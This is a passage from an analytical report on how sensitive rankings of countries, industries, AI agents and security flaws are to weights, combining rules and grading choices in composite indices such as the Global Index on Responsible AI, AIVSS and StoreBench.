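The same approach can test changes over time. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, checked countries' improvements on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 and found that more than two-thirds were not robust to the alternative weights. A claim that AI systems have become more agentic, if based on an agenticness index, could have the same problem, since progress on one dimension and not another may look like overall progress only under some weights.

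### An audit with 47 versions of an index

The Joint Research Centre's Competence Centre on Composite Indicators developed an auditing tool called the COIN Tool. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) rank 135 countries on how well they govern AI, using 38 indicators, and report a "pre-audit" with an adapted version of the tool. They describe the pre-audit as independent, but not as an audit by the Joint Research Centre itself. Daniela Benavente, one of the index's authors, also helped to write the tool's user guide.

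The index groups its indicators into three pillars: government policy on AI (60 per cent of the weight), civil society engagement (10 per cent), and enabling conditions such as the rule of law (30 per cent). The raw score is a weighted arithmetic mean. A country then loses up to 10 per cent of its score if its government uses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

In the pre-audit, replacing the estimates for missing values with zeros moved Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda by at least ten places each. The tool also flags indicators that nearly duplicate each other (a correlation above 0.92) or are only weakly related (below 0.30). One indicator, on fairness and non-discrimination, had a correlation of 0.93 with its dimension. Adeleke and colleagues accept that they could have given it less weight, but they kept equal weights because these are simpler to communicate.

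For the main test, the tool computed 47 versions of the ranking:

- 42 versions combine seven ways of normalizing, three sets of weights (the published ones, equal ones and random ones within a set range) and two means, arithmetic and geometric.
- Four versions rank the countries directly from their ranks on the indicators, ignoring the pillars or the sizes of the gaps.
- One version counts majorities pair by pair.

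Arithmetic means with different normalizations changed the ranking least. Changing the weights had a larger effect, and equal weights changed the ranking more than random ones. Rules that use only ranks moved countries further still, and the geometric mean moved them furthest, especially with equal weights. As in the invented example above, the two choices had more effect together than separately.

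The geometric mean produced the largest changes in the ranking, probably because many countries score zero on many of the policy indicators and a zero lowers a geometric mean sharply. The changes were this large even though the tool softens the effect by adding 50 to each pillar score before multiplying and subtracting 50 afterwards. A country with 60 on policy, 0 on civil society and 30 on enabling conditions gets 45 with the arithmetic mean, 0 with an ordinary geometric mean and about 42 with the softened one.

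Adeleke and colleagues calculate their published rank intervals from 15 of the 47 versions, those with a linear normalization and an arithmetic mean, and drop each country's highest and lowest rank. The table shows some of the results.

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Germany | 6 | 6–8 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| Mexico | 81 | 63–85 |
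| South Sudan | 135 | 135–135 |

The published rank is often close to one end of the interval. Most alternative versions that move China move it down, and most that move South Africa move it up. Someone who saw only the published ranking couldn't tell that it placed China high and South Africa low compared with these alternatives.

The intervals are widest in the middle of the ranking. About half of the countries in the middle third have an interval more than ten places wide, compared with about a quarter of those in the top and bottom thirds. Adeleke and colleagues conclude that the choice of weights and rule affects "a few countries", but by their own count, only 65 per cent of countries stay within ten places and about 47 countries do not.

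They defend the narrower set of versions as consistent with the assumptions of their index. This is a weak reason for leaving out the geometric mean, since the test is meant to show what happens if those assumptions are wrong. A better reason would be about the subject being measured, so that a reader could disagree with it. For example, a country with no AI policy on some topic in 2026 may just not have written one yet, and a formula that treats this as a near-total failure would be unreasonable.

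They also say that if one country leads another on all three pillars, methodological choices cannot change the order of the two. This is true of the pillar weights and the means, but the pillar scores depend on which indicators the builder included and how it normalized them. The penalty can also reverse the order. A country that leads on every pillar and has a raw score of 50 ends up with 45 after the maximum penalty, behind a country with 47 and no penalty.

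### Random weights and the Global AI Index

Tortoise Media, a British news company, publishes the Global AI Index, which ranks countries by their AI capacity. The 2023 edition covered 62 countries and seven criteria, with 26 per cent of the weight on research, 24 per cent on commercial ventures and only 4 per cent on government strategy. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) recomputed the ranking many times, each time weighting every criterion by a random number between 0 and 1. They then built a consensus ranking, which places one country above another if it ranked higher in more than half of the draws.

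The United States, China and Singapore kept the first three places. The United Kingdom dropped from 4th to 7th, and Israel and Switzerland left the top ten. Among all 62 countries, about 570 of the 1,891 pairs (30 per cent) were in the opposite order in the consensus ranking. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs.

Campello and colleagues also drew random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, with research always first and government strategy always last. The top four stayed the same, but Canada fell from 5th to 7th and South Korea from 6th to 9th, and about 26 per cent of all pairs of countries still changed order. So agreeing on which criteria matter most settles the top four places in this ranking but few of the others.

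In another of their examples, moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure makes Canada and South Korea swap places. This shows only that the two countries are nearly tied, and almost any ranking of 62 countries will contain a pair that close.

Their claim that the consensus ranking is more robust than Tortoise's is also weaker than it looks. The median distance from the simulated rankings was about 0.25 for Tortoise's published ranking and 0.1 for the consensus ranking. But they built the consensus ranking from the same simulations, so it was bound to be close to them. It still depends on weights, too. If each weight is a random number between 0 and 1, every criterion gets a seventh of the total on average, so the consensus should be close to an equal-weighted ranking. Only about 7 per cent of the draws would give research at least the 26 per cent that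 Tortoise gave it.

### High correlations and noisy scores

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how well 31 jurisdictions are prepared for the possibility of AI systems becoming sentient. Language models scored each jurisdiction in six categories, and people reviewed the results. The index is a weighted arithmetic mean, with 20 per cent each for policy and for the readiness of professions such as medicine and law, and 15 per cent for each of the other four categories.

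Rost reports three kinds of check on the ranking.

| Change | Rank correlation with the published ranking |
|---|---|
| The two largest weights moved by 5 points | Above 0.99 |
| Equal weights | 0.995 |
| Geometric mean | 0.982 |
| 30 per cent each for research and adaptive capacity, 10 per cent for the rest | 0.957 |

The first two tests were almost certain to produce good numbers like these. Switching to equal weights moves no weight by more than 3.4 percentage points. A rank correlation can also stay high when many jurisdictions change places. With 31 jurisdictions, 0.957 corresponds to a typical (root mean square) shift of about 2.6 places, and in that test 10 of the 31 moved into a different readiness tier. Under the geometric mean, the average shift was 1.1 places, but Italy fell from 24th to 29th, largely because it scored only 5 out of 100 on both institutional engagement and public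 discourse.

Dominance can be checked directly because Rost publishes all the category scores. In 247 of the 465 pairs of jurisdictions (53 per cent), no positive weights can reverse the order. If the six categories were unrelated, the share would be about 3 per cent. The ranking is probably so stable mainly because the categories are strongly correlated, with one principal component accounting for 71 per cent of the variance.

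The top of the ranking is much less secure. Among the first ten jurisdictions, one dominates the other in only 9 of 45 pairs. Rost notes that the United Kingdom and the European Union stayed first and second in every weighting tested. The United Kingdom dominates the European Union, so no choice of weights reverses their order. But the United States could overtake the European Union, because it scores 45 for institutional engagement and the European Union only 25. On the rounded category scores, the United States catches up at an ε of 0.13, which means raising the weight on institutional engagement from 15 to about 26 per cent. Rost's most extreme test gave 30 per cent to two other categories, and the European Union scores well on both.

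The scores are a larger source of uncertainty than the weights. Rost had the language models score some jurisdictions several times, and the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.4 points. Ten jurisdictions, from Austria in 9th place to Belgium in 18th, lie within 6 points of one another. The Netherlands scored between 30.4 and 50.3. If the other scores stayed as published, its lowest score would put it 19th and its highest would put it first. Rost sensibly recommends relying on the tiers and treating ranks within a tier as indicative, although France and Austria are in different tiers and only 1.2 points apart.

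A test that varies only the weights would miss all this. If an agenticness index relies on human or language-model graders, every simulation should redraw the grades as well as the weights.

### A test too narrow to fail

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) measures how far companies fall short of what AI could do for them. Barr first scores 22 industries on how much of their work AI could take over. Each score is a weighted geometric mean of six dimensions, with weights between 0.10 and 0.25, and Barr then lowers the scores of strictly regulated industries. Barr randomly varies the weights by up to 0.05 in either direction, 10,000 times, and reports the results for five of the 22 industries.

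| Industry | Score | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Software for particular industries | 9.06 | 8.79–9.28 |
| Financial services | 7.83 | 7.50–8.15 |
| Industrial distribution | 6.43 | 6.01–6.84 |
| Healthcare services | 4.27 | 3.97–4.57 |
| Construction | 4.26 | 3.90–4.61 |

Barr reports a mean rank shift of 0.19 places, and says that the rankings are stable and that no two of these industries changed places under any weights. The last claim can't be right, because healthcare and construction score only 0.01 apart, and they change places in about 47 per cent of draws when the scores are recomputed from Barr's published data. Each swap moves two of the five industries by one place, an average of 0.4 places. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.47 gives 0.19, so this one pair accounts for the entire shift that Barr reports.

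Barr supports the claim by saying that the gap between financial services and healthcare, 3.56 points, is 5.9 times the width of the widest interval. But a ranking's stability depends on its smallest gaps, so a large gap between two distant industries doesn't show that closely scored industries would keep their order. Barr also uses an interval of 0.60 for the comparison, while the widest in the table is 0.83, for industrial distribution.

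The other industries in the test have scores so far apart that they could hardly have swapped ranks. Scores on the full list are much closer together. Media scores 7.56, online retail 7.55 and digital health 7.54, while insurance, large banks and legal services all score between 7.80 and 7.92. The test left these industries out, which removed most of the comparisons that a small change in the weights could have reversed.

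The range of the weights was narrow too. A weight of 0.25 could fall only to 0.20 and a weight of 0.10 could rise only to 0.15, so the test never included equal weights, the most common alternative. With equal weights, construction would score 4.39 and healthcare 4.21, reversing their order.

The regulatory penalty probably matters more than the other construction choices. It lowers healthcare's score from 5.75 to 4.27. The penalty formula uses an exponent of 1.5, which Barr says could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 2. Healthcare would score about 4.7 with an exponent of 1, well above construction, and about 3.9 with an exponent of 2, well below it. That range is wider than the one Barr found by changing the weights, so the reported interval leaves out the choice that affects healthcare's score most.

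### Which alternatives are defensible

A test can fail by covering too narrow a range of choices, as Barr's does, or too wide a range. If a builder allows any weights, the only comparisons that hold under all of them are those where one system dominates another, meaning it scores at least as high on every indicator and higher on at least one. A reader may then dismiss most of the ranking because of weights that nobody would defend. The builder therefore needs to justify the range.

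An alternative set of weights is defensible if someone could propose it for the index's stated purpose and accept the trade-offs it implies. For example, they should be able to say that one level of autonomy is worth two levels of generality when deciding which systems need oversight. The weights also need a justification that doesn't depend on the results they produce, so a developer can't justify a set of weights by the fact that it ranks the developer's own system first.

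Varying each weight by 5 percentage points in either direction tests only a narrow range. If two dimensions each have a weight of 0.25, each can vary from 0.20 to 0.30, so the rate of exchange between them varies only from 0.67 to 1.5. Using that range assumes that the builder already knows the correct rate to within about 50 per cent, and nobody has shown anything like this for agenticness.

Several kinds of evidence suggest how wide the range should be:

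- **Different people.** If a panel sets the weights, the range should cover the individual answers, not just the average. A builder can also draw one panel member's complete set of weights at a time, which keeps together the views that one person actually holds.
- **Different methods.** The range should cover the weights that different elicitation methods produce, since these can differ as much as the OECD's two weights for university enrolment did.
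- **Different editions.** The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI gave 20 per cent of the weight to non-state actors, and the second gives 10 per cent to civil society. Adeleke and colleagues say that they want to raise it again when the data improve. The same team could therefore defend at least two quite different weights within a few years.
- **Different definitions.** The range for generality should go down to zero, because most of the schemes described earlier leave it out as a separate dimension.

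The index's stated purpose also narrows the range of weights to test. In the earlier example, the economist gave generality 42 per cent of the weight and efficacy 8 per cent, and the insurer did the reverse. If the index is meant to serve both, the test should cover that whole range. If it is meant only for insurers, the economist's weights aren't a fair alternative, and the builder can leave them out and say so.

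Drawing the weights also needs some care. Campello and colleagues' method rarely produces lopsided weights, so the test will seldom reveal a system that does well only under lopsided weights. Making every possible combination of weights equally likely produces such weights more often. With four dimensions, each one would then get more than 42 per cent of the weight in about a fifth of the draws.

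A builder could report results for more than one range, first the spread within the panel, then the spread across all the purposes the index might serve, and finally dominance. One extra column could give the value of ε for each pair of neighbours in the ranking. Two systems that change order within the panel's own spread are effectively tied, and the builder should show them as tied. If they change order only when the purpose changes, the builder needs to narrow the purpose of the index or publish two rankings.

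## How far rankings of AI systems move when the weights change

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up only four profiles, so these can be tested against every possible set of weights without a simulation. The totals and percentages below are original calculations from their published grades.

### Four profiles under every weighting

With equal weights, Waymo scores 3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.25, ChatGPT-3.5 2.5 and AlphaGo 1.75. Three of the six pairs keep their order under any positive weights because one system dominates the other. Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both rank above AlphaGo, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above ChatGPT-3.5. The order of the other three pairs depends on the weights. In the table, A, E, C and G are the weights on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

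| Pair | Leader's advantage | The order reverses when |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A + E − G | G is more than A + E |
| Waymo over ChatGPT-3.5 | 2A + 2E + C − G | G is more than 2A + 2E + C |
| ChatGPT-3.5 over AlphaGo | E + C + 2G − A | A is more than E + C + 2G |

To find out how often each reversal happens, suppose that every set of four weights adding up to 1 is equally likely. One way to draw such a set is to take four independent numbers from an exponential distribution, which describes waiting times between random events, and divide each by their sum. For numbers of this kind, the chance that one of them exceeds a × (the next) + b × (the one after) and so on is

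1 ÷ (1 + a) × 1 ÷ (1 + b) × …

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes Waymo in 1/4 of all weightings (1/2 × 1/2). ChatGPT-3.5 passes Waymo in 1/18 (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2), and AlphaGo passes ChatGPT-3.5 in 1/12 (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3).

Four systems could in principle finish in 24 different orders, but these profiles allow only four.

| Ranking | Share of weightings |
|---|---|
| Waymo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo | 67% |
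| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Waymo, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo | 19% |
| Waymo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-3.5, Waymo, AlphaGo | 6% |

Waymo is more likely to rank first, but it can fall to third, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first or second under every weighting.

The 25 per cent figure depends on how the builder draws the weights. If each weight is a random number between 0 and 1, as in Campello and colleagues' test of the Global AI Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes Waymo in only 17 per cent of draws, ChatGPT-3.5 passes Waymo in 1 per cent and AlphaGo passes ChatGPT-3.5 in 2 per cent. If the builder starts from equal weights and moves each by at most 5 percentage points, the ranking never changes, because generality gets at most 0.30 while autonomy and efficacy together get at least 0.40. A builder who ran only this second test could truthfully report that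 the ranking is stable.

The rule for combining the grades also matters, though less than the weights do.

| Rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes Waymo | ChatGPT-3.5 passes Waymo | AlphaGo passes ChatGPT-3.5 | Equal-weight order survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the grades | 25% | 6% | 8% | 67% |
| Arithmetic mean after min–max scaling within the group | 30% | 7% | 10% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 34% | 8% | 5% | 61% |
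| Majority count | 25% | 13% | 13% | 63% |

Min–max scaling helps Claude 3.5 Sonnet because scores in this group span three levels on efficacy but only two on the other dimensions, so each level of efficacy, where Waymo leads, counts for less after scaling. The geometric mean also helps Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because going from 2 to 3 on generality is a 50 per cent increase, while going from 3 to 4 on autonomy or efficacy is a 33 per cent increase.

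### The one question that decides first place

The weight on goal complexity doesn't affect the order of the two leaders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Waymo, because both score 4 on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first only if generality has more weight than autonomy and efficacy combined. If a panel gives either autonomy or efficacy at least as much weight as generality, Waymo comes first whatever the exact weights. If the panel gives generality more weight than autonomy and more than efficacy, taken separately, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first in three-quarters of the weightings that fit this view.

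To rank these systems, the panel needs to answer one question about generality, and perhaps a second about how large the difference is, rather than agree on four precise weights. Starting from equal weights and taking the extra weight evenly from the other three dimensions, generality has to rise from 25 to 40 per cent before Claude 3.5 Sonnet draws level. A weight of that size is plausible, since the economist in the earlier example gave generality 42 per cent.

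Leaving out a dimension can have a similar effect. With equal weights, Waymo stays ahead if the index omits goal complexity, but the two systems tie at 3.33 if it omits either autonomy or efficacy. A builder could easily justify omitting efficacy, for example because it depends more on where the system is installed than on the system itself.

### Changing a grade instead of a weight

Waymo leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one point, 14 to 13, before the totals are divided by four. Under equal weights, a one-level change in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's favour on any dimension therefore produces a tie. The two systems have eight grades between them, so there are 16 ways to move one grade up or down by one level.

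| Change of one level | Result with equal weights | Share of weightings that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first |
|---|---|---|
| For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy, efficacy or goal complexity | Tie | 50% |
| For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on generality | Tie | 44% |
| None | Waymo by 0.25 | 25% |
| For Waymo on autonomy or efficacy | Waymo by 0.5 | 17% |
| For Waymo on goal complexity | Waymo by 0.5 | 13% |
| For Waymo on generality | Waymo by 0.5 | 0% |

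A change "for" a system means that its own grade rises or its rival's falls. One disagreement about a grade can move the share from 25 per cent to anywhere between 0 and 50, a bigger shift than switching between the four combining rules produces.

Some of these changes would be reasonable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo a 4 for efficacy, meaning intermediate control of a physical environment, but they also describe it as "constrained to the transportation domain". A strict grader might give Waymo a 3, the lowest grade of real impact, on the grounds that a car's effect on traffic is localized and limited in scope. But that grade also requires the effects to be temporary, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a car's actions can't be undone.

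The ranking also depends on how many points the efficacy matrix gives for the kind of environment. If each step from simulated to mediated to physical counted for half as much, Waymo's lead would halve to 0.125 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would come first in a third of all weightings. If the kind of environment counted for nothing, both systems would get 2 for efficacy and tie at 3.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would come first in half of all weightings. OpenAI's 2023 white paper offers an argument for this last version, since it keeps physical embodiment separate from agenticness.

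Several grades may be wrong at once. If each of the eight grades is equally likely to be right, one level too high or one level too low, then with equal weights Waymo stays ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 58 per cent of cases, ties with it in 15 per cent and falls behind it in 26 per cent. This assumption probably overstates how much graders disagree, because two careful graders would give the same grade more than a third of the time. Still, grading errors alone could put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead about as often as letting the weights vary freely does.

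The ranking would no longer depend on the weights if a general-purpose system caught up on the dimensions where it was behind. A successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one more level of autonomy and one more of efficacy would have a profile of 4, 4, 4 and 3 and would rank above Waymo under any positive weights.

### Security scores with another formula

The published scores can be tested in the same way. AIVSS rates security flaws and not whole systems, but its formula shows how much depends on the rule for combining two inputs. Take two invented flaws, and set the threat and mitigation multipliers to 1:

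- The first is severe in itself, with a CVSS score of 9, but sits in an agent with a factor sum of only 3. Its AIVSS score is 9 + 1 × 0.3 = 9.3.
- The other has a CVSS score of 5 and sits in a highly agentic system with a factor sum of 8. Its AIVSS score is 5 + 5 × 0.8 = 9.0.

A plain average of the two inputs would give 6.0 and 6.5, reversing the order. OWASP has good reason not to use an average for security work. It treats the CVSS score as a floor, and an average would let a dangerous flaw drop from 9 to 6 just because the agent has little autonomy or memory. An average might be better for judging which agent is more worrying in general.

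OWASP would treat scores of 9.3 and 9.0 as equivalent, since both fall in the critical band. But cutting the threat multiplier by 3 per cent, to OWASP's default of 0.97, changes the scores to 9.3 and 8.9. The second flaw is then only "high", and OWASP says that differences across a band boundary are meaningful and that people should act on them.

OWASP's worked examples are a more realistic test. The table below shows eight of them recalculated to two decimal places under two alternatives. The first doubles the weights on autonomy, tools and identity and rescales the factor sum to a maximum of 10. The second takes the plain average of the CVSS score and the original factor sum.

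| Flaw | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | AIVSS, three factors doubled | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked orchestrating agent | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.95 | 9.96 | 9.45 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.92 | 9.94 | 9.20 |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.74 | 9.80 | 7.90 |
| Leftover administrator credentials | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.71 | 9.77 | 8.35 |
| Failure spreading between agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.35 | 9.26 | 7.55 |
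| Impersonation with a deepfake | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.29 | 9.44 | 7.45 |
| False data fed to a water-treatment agent | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.16 | 9.10 | 7.20 |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.86 | 8.62 | 6.65 |

Each alternative swaps only one pair of neighbours in the ranking. Doubling the three factors moves the deepfake above the spreading failure, and the plain average moves the leftover credentials above the compromised library. OWASP warns that its formula can significantly change how flaws rank compared with their CVSS scores, but in these examples it only separates two flaws that tied at 9.4 and swaps one close pair.

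However, the examples are a weak test because the flaws with high CVSS scores mostly have high factor sums too. The choice of formula matters most for a severe weakness in a barely agentic system, like the first invented flaw, and the table has no such case.

The severity bands change much more than the order. Under AIVSS, seven of the eight flaws are critical, so they tie under OWASP's rule. Under the plain average, two are critical, five are high and one is medium. A security team with time to fix only two flaws could clearly identify them using the average, but would have almost no basis for choosing using AIVSS.

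The mitigation factor can move a flaw further in the ranking than any of these changes. If a company had partial safeguards against the hijacked orchestrating agent and none against the other flaws, the hijacked agent's score would fall from 9.95 to 8.26, taking it from first place to last. The company may want this, since a flaw with safeguards is less urgent. But the company's own assessor decides whether the safeguards count as partial or strong.

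### A threshold that most agents could fall on either side of

The Agentic Risk Score is easier to move, because Aldridge and Krawciw let each institution choose the weights. Consider a hypothetical trading agent rated 3 for autonomy, 2 for reversibility, 2 for blast radius and 3 for policy mutability. With equal weights it scores exactly 2.5, the threshold for mandatory controls. If the firm gives blast radius a weight of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, the score drops to 2.4. The firm would then face fewer controls, even though it could describe the change as taking blast radius more seriously.

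The agent's score is 2 plus the combined weight on autonomy and mutability, so it reaches 2.5 under exactly half of all possible weightings. Even with its highest published ratings, the news-reading trading strategy described earlier reaches 2.5 only when blast radius gets at least half of the weight, which happens in 1 out of 8 weightings.

These are not special cases. Four dimensions with ratings from 1 to 3 allow 81 different profiles:

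- 16 profiles contain no 3, so no weights can bring them up to 2.5.
- 1 profile has a 3 on every dimension, so it exceeds 2.5 under any weights.
- The other 64, or 79 per cent, can fall on either side of the threshold.

This count allows extreme weights, so it exaggerates the freedom of a firm that has to explain its choice to a regulator. Moving from equal weights to the version with 0.4 on blast radius changes the outcome for far fewer profiles. Of the 81 profiles, 15 reach 2.5 with equal weights, and 11 of those still do with the alternative. The four that drop out have a low or middling rating for blast radius and high ratings elsewhere.

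A regulator who wanted to keep the score could fix the weights for everyone, or require controls whenever any of several published weightings gave an agent 2.5 or more. The second option is stricter and harder to manipulate, because a firm would have to keep its agent below 2.5 under every weighting to avoid the controls.

### Seven current models running a shop

The Go program, the chatbots and the car are only a few systems, and the formulas above use invented or illustrative inputs. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) measures recent models by having them run a simulated online clothing shop, where customers order around the clock, suppliers fail and prices change. Each model gets the same 29 tools and a limited number of operations per 12-hour window of simulated time. Seven models played 11 scenarios of 30 to 45 days, each in three versions with three attempts per version.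 Human contractors with online retail experience ran the same shop under the same rules.

The score is a weighted average of three components. Business (0.7) measures growth in the shop's net assets on a scale set by scripted shopkeeping programs. Reliability (0.2) covers shipping orders on time and dealing with returns. Continuity (0.1) is the share of time windows that the model attended. The table also gives a version that Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried, with weights of 0.5 on business and 0.4 on reliability. They didn't calculate it for the human experts, so that figure is calculated from the experts' published component scores.

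| Operator | Business | Reliability | Published weights | Reliability-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 | 0.777 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
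| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 |

Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, of the seven models, swap places when the weights change. Raghuvanshi and colleagues conclude that the ranking is essentially stable, and they could have made a stronger claim. All seven models score 1.000 for continuity, so that component can't affect the order. In 20 of the 21 pairs, one model scores higher on both of the other components, so no positive weights can reverse their order. In the remaining pair, GPT-5.6 Sol passes Gemini 3.8 Flash once reliability gets more than about 31 per cent of the total weight, if continuity stays at 10 per cent.

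The human experts' lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro also depends on the weights. With continuity again weighted at 10 per cent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes first if reliability's weight falls below about 13 per cent. On business alone, it leads by 0.614 to 0.599.

The two components agree partly because of how the scoring works. The shop pays fines for late orders and unprocessed returns, and the fines reduce its net assets. Poor reliability therefore lowers both the reliability score and the business score. This is a sensible way to model a shop, but it makes the components' agreement weaker evidence of a single underlying skill than it looks.

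### Weights that nobody wrote down

Raghuvanshi and colleagues chose weights for the 11 scenarios as well as for the three-component formula. They weight the scenarios equally, and the ranking is much less secure if those weights can vary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats Claude Opus 4.8 in seven scenarios and loses in four: a failed supplier, a sudden crash in demand, a trade war and a combination of several shocks. On those four, Claude Opus 4.8 averages 0.69 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.63. If these scenarios had 58 per cent of the weight instead of 36, Claude Opus 4.8 would lead.

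Choosing the four scenarios that one model wins is a biased way to argue for that model, but a shop owner who wanted help mainly in emergencies would have a reason to care about a list like this one. With the 11 scenarios as dimensions, one model leads the other on every dimension in only 7 of the 21 pairs, compared with 20 when the dimensions are business and reliability. The ranking from the same attempts therefore hardly depends on the weights when the dimensions are business and reliability, but depends on them considerably when the dimensions are the scenarios.

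Other choices, such as the decision to average the scores, changed the order more than the published weights did. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also report how often each operator passed a minimum score, which they set separately for each scenario and version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed more often than the human experts, 49 per cent to 39, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, 19 per cent to 15.

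The ranking also depends on which human attempts are counted. The experts' 0.708 comes from one chosen attempt in each version of each scenario, and in two cases that attempt was a coached retry. When everyone's earliest completed attempt is used instead, the experts average 0.656 and rank third, behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

Changing the length of the task and the software around the model had the largest effect on the rankings. Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran a separate scenario lasting a full simulated year, and operated the models with Anthropic's Claude Code instead of the open-source program goose. Five of the 21 pairs of models changed order. Muse Spark 1.2 rose from last to fifth, and Qwen3.8-Max rose from fourth to second, although the top four scores lay within 0.01 of one another. The test can't separate the effects of the time span, the software and the extra reasoning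 that the models were allowed. In an index of agents, the choice to score each model under a single operating program would matter at least as much as the weights.

StoreBench measures how well a model performs one job, which is not the same as agenticness. Every model had the same tools and freedom to act, so the results don't distinguish systems by autonomy. They cover a single trade, so they can't measure generality either. StoreBench comes closest to measuring goal complexity, because its task is long and difficult.

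### An index that changes its ingredients

Builders also change weights when they replace the tests in an index. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, says version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Several of those tests have their own version numbers.

If the nine tests counted equally, replacing one could easily reverse the order of two models with close scores. Suppose two models scored the same on the old test, and one beat the other by 18 points on its replacement. The gap between their totals would move by 2 points even though neither model had changed. Comparisons are therefore safest within a single version of the index.

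Artificial Analysis offers two partial remedies. Its Progress Index uses item response theory, as Epoch AI's index does, to put models and tests on one scale, so users can compare models released years apart. This doesn't resolve disagreements about what the tests should cover. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indices for fields such as finance, law, medicine and engineering, so a law firm and an engineering firm can each use a ranking suited to its work. The engineering index includes science and coding by AI agents, for example, while the one for strategy and operations covers business knowledge and the use of business software. These indices measure performance too, so a high rank in any of them doesn't show how much a system does without supervision.

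### Thirty agents on five levels of autonomy

The best survey of autonomy in products in use is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues rate 30 agents on five levels defined by the user's role. The user directs the work at level 1, acts as a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4, and only watches at level 5.

| Kind of agent | Number in the survey | Usual level |
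|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business platforms, while a user is designing an agent | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | 13 | Often 3 to 5 |

Many of these agents would tie on autonomy in an index. The survey included only agents with at least intermediate autonomy, which is grade 3 on the 0 to 5 scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use. If a grader gave each of the 30 agents one grade, only 3, 4 and 5 would be available. Even with ten agents on each grade, 135 of the 435 pairs (31 per cent) would tie, and any other split would produce more ties. The weight on autonomy has no direct effect on which of two tied agents ranks higher, so their order would depend entirely on the other dimensions.

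The survey also leaves out agents that work in only one field, such as Waymo and AlphaGo. The narrowness of these systems makes the ranking of the four profiles sensitive to the weight on generality. An index limited to general-purpose products might therefore look more stable simply because it excludes specialised systems.

Most agents cover a wide range of levels. Staufer and colleagues put Perplexity, an AI search assistant, at level 2 in ordinary use and level 5 when it runs Deep Research. They rate OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. The two products tie if an index builder scores each by its lowest level, but Perplexity leads if the builder uses the highest. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, ranges from level 1 while someone is designing an agent to level 5 when the agent responds to events without approval. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, stays between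 levels 4 and 5, so it is three levels ahead of Breeze on the lowest level and equal to it on the highest.

With a weight of 0.25 on autonomy, a three-level difference changes the total by 0.75, three times the gap between Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The builder could avoid the problem by listing each mode of a product as a separate system, so that Perplexity's search assistant and its Deep Research feature each has its own profile and rank.
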